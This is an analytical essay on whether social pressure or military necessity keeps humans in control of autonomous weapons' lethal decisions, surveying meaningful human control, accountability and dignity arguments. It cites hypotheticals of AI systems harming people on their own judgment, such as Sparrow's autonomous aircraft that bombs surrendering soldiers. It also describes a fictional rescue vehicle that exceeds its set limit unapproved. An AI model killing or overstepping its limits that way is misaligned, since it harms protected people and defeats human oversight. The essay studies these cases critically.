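# Does social pressure or military necessity keep humans in control of lethal decisions?

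## The claim, its terms and how it can be tested

Human control of lethal force means that a person decides whether a weapon attacks a particular target. A person long had to make that decision because weapons, apart from landmines and traps, could not select targets. That changed over the twentieth century with homing torpedoes, cruise missiles and ship-mounted guns that track and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Some drones and missiles now search an area and attack what they find there. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the Pentagon's.

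Military officials have long answered worries about autonomous weapons by promising that a person will stay in charge of killing. There are two main explanations for why militaries would keep that promise. One is social pressure, meaning the political, legal, professional or commercial penalties that people inside or outside a military impose for removing the human. The other is military necessity, meaning that a force needs human judgment to fight effectively and would keep it even without social pressure. If human control depends on social pressure, it lasts only as long as the pressure does, and the pressure is most likely to give way in a desperate war.

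### Where a person can sit in an attack

An attack has five steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: finding an object, identifying it, deciding whether to attack it, striking it, and assessing the result, which may restart the process. *The System and the Singularity*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes war as partly an effort to finish one's own cycle sooner while slowing the enemy's. Software can carry out any of the steps. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against missiles, can carry out all five.

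The usual terms describe how much control a person has over the third step. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and nobody can intervene in time. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, gives Project Maven as an example of a human in the loop. Maven is a Pentagon programme whose software picks out possible targets in drone video and passes them to people who decide. It is therefore a decision-support system, meaning software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. The think tank's example of a human on the loop is the Phalanx in its autonomous mode.

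The Phalanx also shows that these boundaries are not firm. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) published without endorsing, counts it among the weapons whose engagements run too fast for meaningful control or even supervision. A sailor who can stop the gun in principle but never in time is out of the loop, whatever his job title. The human's role can also change during use. On many ships, an operator normally picks the close-in gun's targets but turns on the automatic mode when too many arrive at once.

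A person at the third step may still not make much of a decision. If software has already found and identified the target, the person approving the attack may have nothing to check the identification against, and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) makes them likely to approve. Campaigners therefore ask for meaningful human control, which means that people have enough information, time and power over an attack to make a real decision and answer for it.

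Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) argues that a machine following rules makes no decisions, and that the decision belongs to whoever installed the rules. This has some merit as a point about blame, but it is too broad as an account of control. Any weapon with a programmer would count as under human control, however autonomous it was. The dispute between social pressure and military necessity is about something narrower, a person's judgment on a particular attack at about the time it happens.

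### Where the claim comes from

The claim is that social pressure, more than military necessity, keeps humans in control of lethal decisions. A testable version is that armed forces would already have removed people from some of these decisions, or soon would, if doing so caused them no political, legal, professional or commercial harm.

The sceptical half of the claim, that military necessity will not keep humans in control, is the older half. Adams (2001) made the argument in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, published in the US Army War College quarterly *Parameters*. Adams, a retired army colonel, thought that war was leaving "human space", the battlefield that people can perceive with their senses. He expected future weapons to be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for anyone to direct, and thought the human was becoming a supervisor who stands by in case the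 system fails. He added that the technology was leading to a place "where we may not want to go", which already separates wanting to keep humans in control from needing to.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow came closer to identifying social pressure as what keeps humans in control. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he gave two motives for requiring a human operator to approve every decision to open fire: to escape the ethical dilemmas of machine killing and to avoid the public outcry it would probably provoke. When he contacted the programme manager of Future Combat Systems, the US Army's plan for a largely robotic ground force, the manager quickly insisted that humans would approve such decisions. Sparrow did not expect this requirement to last beyond the short to medium term. He argued that an army with good military reasons to build autonomous weapons has the same reasons to let them choose targets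 and fire, and that the operator may become a disadvantage as the machines improve.

Two years later, the political scientist P. W. Singer examined the assurances that humans would stay in the loop. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) quotes the military scholar Eliot Cohen ("People will always want humans in the loop") and an air force captain who said much the same. It also quotes the journalist Noah Shachtman, who thought the constant repetition understandable because it "helps keep people calm". Singer then describes a series of exceptions, each sensible by itself. Officers want a fallback for when the enemy cuts the radio link, and they want a robot to return fire at a sniper who would be gone before an operator could respond. Every exception makes the next easier to accept, particularly once the machines have a record of hitting the right targets. He concludes that armed autonomous robots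 are coming because they make too much sense to the people who matter.

Singer and Sparrow both treat reassurance and fear of outcry as a large part of what keeps humans in control, and both expect military necessity to prevail. The essay that ICRAC published starts from a similar premise but aims to turn the near-universal repugnance at machines deciding to kill into the "engine" of a movement strong enough to beat claims of military necessity. *Secret Agent Man*, in War on the Rocks, reports a reply from Matthew Hipple, another contributor to the magazine, that necessity will win and opponents of such machines have already lost.

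*Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?* (Herr, 2015) argues that claims that humans are becoming obsolete in war are exaggerated, and points out that analysts made similar predictions in the 1960s.

### Two meanings of military necessity

Hipple uses "necessity" in a practical sense, to mean what it takes to win. Military necessity has a different meaning in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which includes duties to spare civilians and to weigh expected harm to them. The legal principle permits the measures a force needs to defeat its enemy, provided the law does not otherwise forbid them. It does not permit destruction that serves no military purpose, and a commander cannot use it to justify breaking the rules that protect civilians.

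Writers switch between the practical and legal senses of "military necessity". The ICRAC essay has opponents arguing the "military necessity" of robotic weapons, which is the practical sense, and a few paragraphs later weighs military necessity against harm to non-combatants, which is the legal one. A weapon might win battles and still be unlawful, so it can be necessary in the first sense but not the second. If a force obeys a legal duty to keep humans in control even though this reduces its fighting power, that duty counts as social pressure.

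### How pressure reaches a military

Social pressure has no effect until it costs somebody something. It can do so through at least seven channels.

- Voters can punish a government for a killing by machine. Their opposition is conditional, though. Quillette cites polling that Michael Horowitz published in 2016, in which Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and more willing to use them if that protected US forces.
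- Campaigns turn a scattered unease into a demand that diplomats and ministers have to answer.
- Courts act afterwards. As the ICRAC essay observes, in practice the only outside check on a commander's view of what harm to civilians is "excessive" is the chance of a later review, and that chance gives him a reason to think before he fires.
- Legislatures can write the human into law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an advocacy group, asks the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. The proposal lets operational commanders waive the rule and exempts time-critical defences, so it gives way where the military cost of waiting is highest.
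- Allies can withhold bases, intelligence or a place in a coalition.
- Employees can refuse the work. Quillette's author joked in 2018 that the Pentagon would need to find some "non-Googlers" to train its target recognition.
- Officers' own professional norms work from the inside. Shachtman told Singer that since the core skill of a military is "shooting and blowing up things", nobody in it is eager to hand that to machines.

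The last channel is hard to classify. Officers who say that no machine should decide to kill may be defending the honour of their profession, which is social pressure, or reporting that machines do the job badly, which is military necessity. Often they will not distinguish the two themselves.

Social pressure can also work against human control. Sparrow names the "politically unacceptable cost of friendly casualties" and price as the two main sources of military interest in uncrewed combat aircraft. In 2000 the US Senate Armed Services Committee added $246.3 million to its version of the defence bill to speed up unmanned combat systems, with the goal of making a third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed within ten years. A person can still make the decisions for an uncrewed aircraft, but this requires a radio link that an enemy can cut.

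### Military reasons for keeping and for removing the human

The case for human control begins with reliability. An article published by ALSSA, a joint-doctrine centre of the US armed forces, argues that networks cannot be guaranteed at the front and that AI will continue to fall short of people in decisions to fire there. An unreliable weapon may kill its own side, either on its own or because an enemy interferes with it. A Quillette article that favours autonomous weapons concedes that hackers could turn them on friendly forces during a battle, and Dakota Digital Review's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* gives hacked algorithms as the main reason to preserve ultimate human control. An enemy can also deceive a weapon without hacking it. A decoy that fools one copy of a program will fool every copy, whereas a wary operator may notice that something is wrong.

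The nature of command offers a different sort of reason to keep humans in control. *Warfighting*, the US Marine Corps' basic doctrine manual, holds that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" and requires the ability to recognise the essence of a problem. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes the passage with approval but concedes that the pursuit of fast and accurate options may still remove humans from many processes.

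The most common argument on the other side is speed. Quillette argues that a country that relies on the slow human brain may lose its next war. Singer adds that if a robot depends on a radio link to a human, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, a problem now familiar from the war in Ukraine. Manpower also favors autonomy, because uncrewed systems save personnel only if one person can oversee several of them. Future Combat Systems planned for two people to supervise ten ground robots. Yet in the research that Singer cites, giving one operator two drones instead of one cut performance by half on average. An army can respond by hiring more operators or by giving the machines more autonomy, but hiring more operators cancels the saving in personnel.

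Some of Singer's other evidence is weaker. He reports US Army research from 2004 in which armed ground robots with a "quickdraw" response were much more effective than unarmed robots that had to call for fire from elsewhere. This comparison doesn't separate the benefit of being armed from the benefit of not waiting for approval.

The two lists also concern partly different decisions, so evidence that armies need people does not show that a human must approve each attack. The kind of judgment *Warfighting* describes matters most in planning an operation and deciding its purpose. A writer in War on the Rocks expects humans to stay in command "at the mission level" while machines take over individual tasks. If so, Herr would be right that humans still matter in war, even though no human would approve each attack. *Minotaurs Not Centaurs* (2023), an article in *Parameters*, goes further and says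 AI will probably direct groups of human soldiers.

### A test with three quantities

A little arithmetic helps to keep the explanations apart. It is an aid to thought, since nobody can measure these quantities precisely. For a given weapon in a given kind of fight, let v be the military value of the human decision (mistakes caught, decoys refused), c its military cost (targets lost to delay, jamming or wrong refusals, and the operators' time), and s the cost that pressure puts on removing the human, less any pressure in favour of removal. A force that weighs all three keeps the human if

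v + s > c.

If v is greater than c, the human would stay with no pressure at all, and military necessity is explanation enough. Pressure is what sustains control only if

v < c < v + s.

This means that keeping the human is a net military burden, but removing the human would cause more trouble. Above v + s, the human is removed.

In an invented example, an army gets 100 chances a month to strike with armed drones. One unit is the value of one good strike. Operators refuse six attacks a month that would have hit friendly vehicles, and each would have done five units of harm, so v is 30. The army loses ten good strikes a month waiting for approval, so c is 10. An ally has said that it will stop sharing intelligence if the army removes the operators. The general staff puts that loss at 25 units, so s is 25. The table shows what happens as this army's circumstances change.

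| Situation | v | c | s | v + s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear radio links | 30 | 10 | 25 | 55 | Human stays, and would stay without pressure |
| Jamming loses 45 strikes | 30 | 45 | 25 | 55 | Human stays only because of pressure |
| Jamming loses 60 strikes | 30 | 60 | 25 | 55 | Human goes |
| 45 strikes lost, ally softens its threat | 30 | 45 | 10 | 40 | Human goes |
| 45 strikes lost, better software leaves only two mistakes to catch | 10 | 45 | 25 | 35 | Human goes |

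In both of the first two months, an observer would see an operator approving every strike, but the reasons would be entirely different. The last row shows a less obvious danger. The jamming and the politics have not changed, but the software has improved and the operator has less to do.

Social pressure often concerns whether a person is visibly present, while v depends on what that person does. An operator who approves everything adds nothing to v but may still satisfy a parliament or an ally. Pressure can therefore keep a human in the loop who exercises no judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the five seconds to prevent this "rubber-stamping".

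### What each explanation predicts

Suppose c rises because the enemy starts jamming or attacks come faster. If only military necessity keeps humans in control, we should expect all forces facing the same conditions to remove the human at about the point where c passes v, whatever their politics. If social pressure keeps humans in control, we should expect forces to keep the human past that point, and to do so for longer if they answer to critical voters, courts or allies.

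Suppose instead that s falls while the fighting stays the same, perhaps because a campaign runs out of money or a government classifies the programme. Human control should stay the same if the necessity explanation is right, but weaken if the pressure explanation is right and c was already above v. This second kind of case is stronger evidence because it changes the one quantity on which the explanations differ, but it is rare. A war for survival tends to raise c and lower s together, as the Horowitz polling would suggest, so if humans are removed from lethal decisions during such a war, it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

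Keeping a human in control where c is plainly below v, as in a slow, planned strike on a fixed building, is not evidence that social pressure works. If the human is removed when c rises sharply, that shows only that the pressure was too weak to prevent it, not that there was none.

Officials' stated reasons are weak evidence, because officials would say much the same under either explanation. A general who needs human judgment will say that humans must decide, and so will one who would rather do without it but fears the headlines. The programme manager who reassured Sparrow could have had either motive. Officials also have an interest in presenting a constraint as a principle they chose. Internal papers are somewhat better evidence because they were not meant to calm the public, and the ones Singer collected differ from the speeches. In 2005 the US Joint Forces Command produced a report subtitled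 "Taking the Human Out of the Loop", and by 2007 the army had asked for proposals for a system capable of fully autonomous engagement. But a study or a request for proposals does not show that forces will field such a weapon. Better evidence comes from what forces do when human control puts them at a disadvantage, such as which mode they switch a weapon to when targets come too fast, and what they let a drone do after it loses its link.

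## What meaningful human control asks for, and the arguments over it

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a reply to a government promise. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note on unmanned systems that once a drone could find targets and report them to a supervisor, it would be "only a small technical step" to let it fire on its own sensor data. This would be legal, the ministry added, if the system could assess targets as the law requires. Article 36, a British organisation that works for legal limits on weapons, compared the two statements in *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). It asked the government to explain the promise and proposed that international law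 require "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the organisation with putting human control at the centre of the debate.

The ministry's reasons for caution were practical. It expected the testing and certification of such software to be slow and very expensive, and it thought machines would struggle with the ambiguity of real battlefields until artificial intelligence improved, probably in less than 15 years, or by 2026. In the passages that Article 36 quotes, it did not object in principle to a machine that fires by itself. The promise came from a minister answering to Parliament, while the planners' reason for keeping the human would lapse once the technology improved. One doctrine note cannot show what the ministry would have done without public scrutiny, but the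 contrast resembles the one Singer found between American speeches and internal reports.

The promise was also open to interpretation. In a June 2013 debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a minister repeated it but conceded that a few defensive weapons could run automatically. The minister offered the reassurance that a person always sets the parameters of the automatic mode. Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters cannot be enough, because nobody imagines an autonomous weapon for which a person sets none. Before the international talks of 2017, Article 36 reported that the government now called a working definition of human control "an essential first step". According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, the government's later defence AI strategy rules out attacks without "context-appropriate human involvement", but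 the government still decides what involvement is appropriate in each context.

### The elements of control

Article 36 first asked that a person have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, take a positive action to start the attack, and be accountable for what follows. Article 36 (2016) then gave diplomats a fuller list.

- The weapon has to be predictable and reliable, and its users have to be able to understand how it works.
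- The people planning the attack need accurate information about its purpose, the kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, and the place where it will operate, including any civilians there.
- A person has to judge the attack and start it while that information is still fresh, and may need to be able to stop the weapon if it runs for long.
- The commander has to answer for the result, and so do the people who build and maintain the weapon or supply its information.

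Article 36 derives the requirement for meaningful human control from two premises: that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them, without understanding what is going on, does not have control. "Meaningful" refers to the level of control a person must have. The organisation admits that the word is a placeholder and that "sufficient" or "appropriate" would also leave that level undefined.

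The last three words of the original phrase, "meaningful human control over individual attacks", matter more than "meaningful", but others soon dropped them. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that without those words the phrase could refer to control over weapon systems or over their critical functions. A commander can control a weapon system by deciding when to switch it on, without controlling what it hits.

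The use of "an attack" as the unit of control comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, which places duties on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". They must check the target, choose means that spare civilians, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The advocacy group Article 36 reads these as duties that people must perform afresh for every attack. But an attack may include several strikes on several objects, so the term can be applied broadly. If a force could call a month of hunting tanks across a province "an attack", a single legal judgment at the start would cover all of it.

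This is why limits on area and duration have such a large place in the proposal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that groups of civilians wander into a stretch of farmland at an average rate of one per square kilometre every ten hours, independently of each other. If a weapon searches an area of A square kilometres for T hours, the chance that at least one group enters the search area is

1 − e^(−0.1 × A × T).

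The chance is about 5 per cent for one square kilometre and half an hour, and above 99 per cent for ten square kilometres and five hours. The commander knew the same amount about the ground at launch in both cases. Article 36 adds that the comparison only works between equally complicated places, since a large area of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area of town.

### Two conditions, and one strike

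Article 36's list sets out what a commander should know and do, but not why this amounts to control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its explanation on the philosophy of free will. It adapts a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive one condition for meaningful human control from each requirement.

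They call the first condition tracking. Imagine that a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its software finds a target and then dives onto it, to destroy a howitzer in a field. She would not want it to dive if children were playing beside the gun. For the weapon to track the children,

- if there were no children, it would not register children; and
- if there were children, it would register them.

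The weapon's behaviour also has to follow from her reasons, so that it breaks off the attack if it detects children. The conditions also concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a clean hit on a howitzer in an empty field proves little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without error, but was later found to be relying on snow in the background. A weapon could likewise destroy guns all winter by relying on the snow around them.

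The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them to account for it. The table applies the two conditions to variations on the howitzer strike.

| Version of the strike | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognises children and breaks off; commander understands the software and accepts responsibility | Yes | Yes |
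| Software cannot recognise children; engineers know this but leave the matter to commanders; commander believes the software checks | No | No |
| Software cannot recognise children; commander knows this, has checked that the field is empty, and limits the flight to ten minutes | Yes, while the field stays empty | Yes |
| An operator approves the dive from a picture too coarse to show children, and believes it would show them | No | No, unless somebody else understands the weapon and accepts responsibility |
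| Software cannot recognise children; commander knows this, knows children are there, and launches anyway | Yes | Yes |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thus hold that a person in the loop is neither enough for control nor always necessary. On this they disagree with Peter Asaro, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, who holds that a human operator has to decide on each attack close to the time it happens. They also reject the view that NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough, because a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that she does. They conclude that, with the technology they describe, a weapon that starts attacks unsupervised in a cluttered environment is not under meaningful human control, but they leave open that a future one might be.

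A commander who knowingly kills children is an awkward case because she can still have meaningful human control over her weapon. The weapon tracks her reasons, even though they are criminal, and the act can be traced back to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this result. They hold that meaningful human control does not make an attack right, but does ensure that there is someone to convict if the attack is a crime.

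Much of what these conditions require is ordinary good engineering and training, which an army would want even without a campaign. It does not want a howitzer-hunting drone that detects snow instead of howitzers, and it has good reason to teach its officers what the drone can and cannot see. The dispute is over requiring a person to judge each attack even when the weapon would work well enough without that judgment.

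### Who judges better

The most familiar argument for that judgment is that machines cannot apply the law. Distinction, the rule that attackers must separate military targets from civilians, is difficult to apply when fighters wear ordinary clothes, because a weapon would need to tell a farmer from a farmer who has joined the fighting. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula sets how much harm is excessive. The British ministry had described such questions as hard for a machine to "solve". Article 36 objected to that word because lawyers and states disagree about the answers and somebody has to make a moral judgment.

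The roboticist Ronald Arkin replies that the comparison should be with real soldiers. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, quote his argument that designers can build robots without the emotions that cloud judgment or produce anger and frustration in battle. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law and an adviser to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, makes a more general version of this argument in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that critics have in mind a soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and does what he intends, and that decades of psychological research show that no such person exists. He groups soldiers' failings into cognitive biases, physiological limits, the constraints of the situation, negative emotions and social biases. He thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the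 law better than soldiers do. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2020) similarly claims that human control may become unnecessary for weapons that learn from data, or may even reduce compliance with the law.

Heller's evidence applies most strongly to a frightened infantryman. Meaningful human control often puts the decision with someone at a screen, far from danger, who is less likely to panic but still prone to cognitive bias and to deferring to the machine. The requirement also pairs a person with a machine, so the relevant question is whether the pair makes fewer unlawful attacks than the machine alone. A reviewer who catches some errors and introduces others could raise or lower the number, and the effect probably differs between a planned strike and a firefight.

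Heller would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". People would satisfy themselves before deployment that a weapon can perform lawfully, and would not need to control each attack. This would suit a force that faces jamming, because certification does not depend on a radio link. But a certificate covers a particular version of the software in particular conditions. Renic and Schwarz point out that makers train these systems on data as well as programming them, that slightly unfamiliar data can confound them, and that frequent updates complicate verification. Article 36 also worried about relying on national reviews of new weapons, because if autonomy gradually widens what counts as an attack, the standard that reviewers apply loosens too. Outsiders could not easily notice this where reviews are unpublished, as in Britain.

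The argument from competence is the argument for human control most likely to persuade generals, because a weapon that misidentifies targets will sooner or later hit their own troops. They need it to tell friend from enemy in order to fight at all, but they care whether it can tell enemies from civilians mostly because of law, politics or conscience. If Arkin and Heller are right, better software will eventually remove the generals' reason for wanting human control, and anyone who defended such control only on grounds of competence will have to give it up.

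### Whether the machine decides anything

Heller also argues, as Quillette did, that an autonomous weapon following rules decides nothing, because the people who set the rules already have. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, objects that someone who launches such a weapon does not know what it will strike, where or when, and so does not apply their intention to the specific attack. Heller answers with examples that few people found troubling. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range when a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. The Cold War CAPTOR mine fired a torpedo at whatever matched the sound of a Soviet submarine. Infantry also practise "reconnaissance by fire", shooting at a suspected position to see whether anyone shoots back.

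In its 2016 paper, Article 36 agrees with Heller's premise that only human beings, not machines, can apply legal rules. It concludes that a human being has to apply the rules to each attack, while Heller concludes that the human who set the targeting rules has already done so. They therefore disagree about how general a human decision can be and still count as a decision about a particular attack. Heller's torpedo example supports his argument less than he suggests. There are few civilian submarines, so a rule as broad as "attack any submarine here" can be safe at sea, whereas "attack any truck here" is dangerous on a road. His infantry examples are stronger, and they show that armies have long accepted quite indefinite human intentions on land.

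### Who answers for the dead

Sparrow asks whom a court could try if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime for a human. This problem would remain even if machines judged well most of the time. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

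The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could choose wrong targets. If it learns from experience, they also could not have predicted what it would do, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The case for blaming the officer who launched it is stronger, since commanders already answer for artillery shells that land off target, but a shell does not choose its target. Sparrow argues that the more the machine selects its own targets, the less the officer's orders determine the outcome and the less fair it is to punish the officer. Few people would take the trial of a machine seriously. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for his death, and we treat him like vermin if no one does.

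Lawyers can reply with command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors criminally liable for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Heller thinks critics greatly overstate the accountability gap and sees no significant difference here between soldiers and autonomous weapons. That seems right in many cases. A commander who launches a weapon she knows cannot spare civilians is guilty under any account. The hard case is a commander who had good reason to trust a weapon that then did something terrible. Command responsibility normally requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine cannot form a criminal intention, so a prosecutor would have to extend the doctrine to machines or show that the commander was at fault in launching the weapon.

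Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest another solution, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do, even without having caused it. This meets Sparrow's objection about fairness, because the person volunteered. It is less likely to give a dead prisoner's family the account Sparrow thinks they deserve of who decided and why.

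Sparrow noticed that keeping an operator does not fully solve the problem either. A fighter pilot may fire because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, and if the computer is wrong, it is unclear how much the pilot is to blame. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, describes the whole purpose of meaningful human control as avoiding such gaps in responsibility, which requires more than having a person fire the weapon.

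An army has some use for accountability, since it cannot correct mistakes that it cannot attribute, but flight records and a competent inquiry would let it attribute them without an operator. Individual officers have a stronger motive to keep humans in control, because they do not want to go to prison for what a machine did. That motive exists only where prosecution is a real prospect, so it is social pressure, even though it affects the armed forces through their own self-interest. If a general accepted responsibility in advance for whatever the machine did, junior officers would no longer have that worry and might stop resisting autonomy.

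### Dignity

Asaro argued in 2012 for a ban on autonomous weapons, partly because of what he called the dehumanisation of lethal decision-making. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, made the most uncompromising version of this argument. Heyns (2017) argues that the rights to life and dignity would forbid full autonomy in the use of force even if autonomous weapons came to target better than people and could save many lives. Someone facing a machine, he reasons, has not even a slim chance of appealing to an opponent's humanity, and the machine treats them as an object to process.

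The usual response is that war is already like this, since a soldier under high-altitude bombing cannot appeal to anyone. Heller thinks that critics rely on a romantic picture of face-to-face combat. Sparrow's later case, in *Robots and Respect*, rests on respect for the enemy. *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016) replies that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory. Heller adds that Sparrow concedes a good deal by allowing that one might think of the robot as a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the officer who releases it and the people that officer means to kill.

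The dignity argument survives this objection if its defenders also condemn some existing weapons, or say that a bomber crew at least chose the particular target and a robot's commander did not. Either position is coherent, but neither is likely to persuade an army. Heyns grants that the machine may fight better and save lives, so his argument doesn't rely on any military benefit of keeping a person in control. A force that keeps one for his reason may fight less well and lose more lives, and somebody has to make it willing to accept that. Some officers would accept it for the honour of their profession. Heller cites Johnson and Axinn, who tie military honour to a willingness to risk sacrifice. But a drone operator in an office takes no such risk either, so honour in that sense supports sending soldiers into danger more than it supports having a person approve each strike.

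### What systematic killing does to restraint

Renic and Schwarz worry less about a machine's errors than about its efficiency. They accept that human soldiers commit atrocities in anger, but point out that some of the worst killing was dispassionate. Perpetrators sorted people into categories, spread responsibility through an organisation and killed by routine. In one of their examples, the Second Boer War, the British army swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. An autonomous weapon has to classify people in order to attack them, so in their view this way of killing is part of how the weapon works. They expect it to lower the moral standing of the targets and weaken the moral agency of commanders and operators.

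This is a useful correction to Arkin, because removing anger does nothing about cruelty that never depended on anger. The history proves less about human control, though, because people carried out the Boer War drives at every stage, and a person approving attacks from a machine's list could easily become one more component of the system. Renic and Schwarz make the same point by quoting the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that whatever an organisation uses as an element in a machine "is in fact an element in the machine". Defenders of autonomous weapons can also answer that the laws of war are a system of categories, and that software programmed not to fire at anything marked with a red cross is systematic restraint. Renic and Schwarz accept that not all systematic warfare is objectionable. They object to the intensified kind, in which calculation and optimisation for killing take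 over.

Armies have their own reasons to care about restraint. An enemy who expects to be massacred will not surrender, and Johnson and Axinn argue that dishonourable conduct can breed enough hatred to prevent peace for a very long time. But these harms come later and fall on the whole country, while a drone that fires faster helps the battalion today. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons concerns the decision to go to war: if fewer soldiers and civilians die, democracies may fight more readily. He notes that most weapons of the past century had the same effect. Remotely piloted drones also have it, even with a human in the loop.

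### Soldiers who can refuse

Soldiers can disobey orders, and military law in many countries requires them to when an order is plainly criminal. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd or shut a parliament has to consider that they may refuse. Robots may simply carry out the order. Article 36 came close to this argument in a note to its 2013 paper. It wrote that the rules of war get their force from people who repeatedly choose to comply when they are free to do otherwise, and that hardly anyone would want to deploy a machine that was free to break the law.

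The political version of the argument depends on how many people must cooperate. A president who loses an election and wants the army to surround the legislature needs thousands of people to go along, and he may not try if he doubts they will. If the army is made up of robots, he needs only a few technicians and the officers who hold the passwords.

One reply to the argument that soldiers can refuse orders is that machines could be programmed to refuse them too, such as orders to fire inside the capital. But whoever controls the software can delete such a rule, and a machine would have trouble judging whether the person giving the orders still lawfully holds office. A stronger reply is that soldiers are an unreliable safeguard, since many have obeyed orders to shoot protesters or depose governments. Even so, the chance that soldiers will refuse can still deter a ruler, who doesn't know in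 advance whether they will obey.

The argument supports a broader demand than meaningful human control as Article 36 defines it. Ten well-informed operators could each judge every attack by a hundred drones. That would satisfy every element on the organisation's list, but a would-be dictator would need the loyalty of only ten people. To preserve refusal as a check, a country would have to limit how much force a small group can command, a requirement that concerns the size and make-up of its armed forces.

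Commanders have little military reason to want this, since an operator who may refuse is a risk to the mission, except when the refusal catches a mistake. Officers with a strong constitutional tradition may value the right to refuse, a professional norm that this report counts as social pressure from within. Legislatures, courts and opposition parties have the most at stake, since they are the likely targets of a coup. They would need to insist early, because a ruler who is already planning to use the army at home will not be persuaded and may control the bodies that could have forced him to keep the soldiers.

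### Command in place of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) start from what armed forces want. In *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that direct human control defeats the purpose of autonomy, which is to act quickly and keep working when communications are jammed. They would instead adapt mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army and which many Western forces now say they follow. A commander states an operation's purpose, desired result and acceptable risks, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Under meaningful human command, some of those subordinates would be machines. The term comes from Devitt (2023), who compared the instructions given to a weapon in advance with patients' written directives about their future medical care.

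Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional rescue. A commander needs to get a wounded soldier to surgery, but enemy missiles keep helicopters away, so she sends an uncrewed ground vehicle. It offers three routes. She chooses the partly concealed one and tells the vehicle to report if its exposure to detection rises above set limits or if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2 to 3 per cent, which it is allowed to accept. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the mission was to save the soldier, and the commander approves when the message reaches her.

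The proposal keeps several of Article 36's elements, since the commander knows the purpose and the setting and sets limits in advance. But it drops the assumption that a person can step in whenever the machine reaches those limits. It also holds the military unit as a whole accountable, which is hard to reconcile with the tracing condition, because tracing requires some individual who understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. Mission command among people depends on mutual trust, which Hepworth and colleagues say does not apply to machines. They would replace it with the commander's confidence in the machine, based on training and testing, but this brings back the problems of certification.

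The case for human command rests entirely on military grounds, so it is a good indication of which human role a force might keep without outside pressure. War on the Rocks forecast the same division, in which people command the mission but can hand over tasks such as approving individual strikes. Hepworth and colleagues work at universities and a research institute, so their argument is evidence about military reasoning, not about any army's policy.

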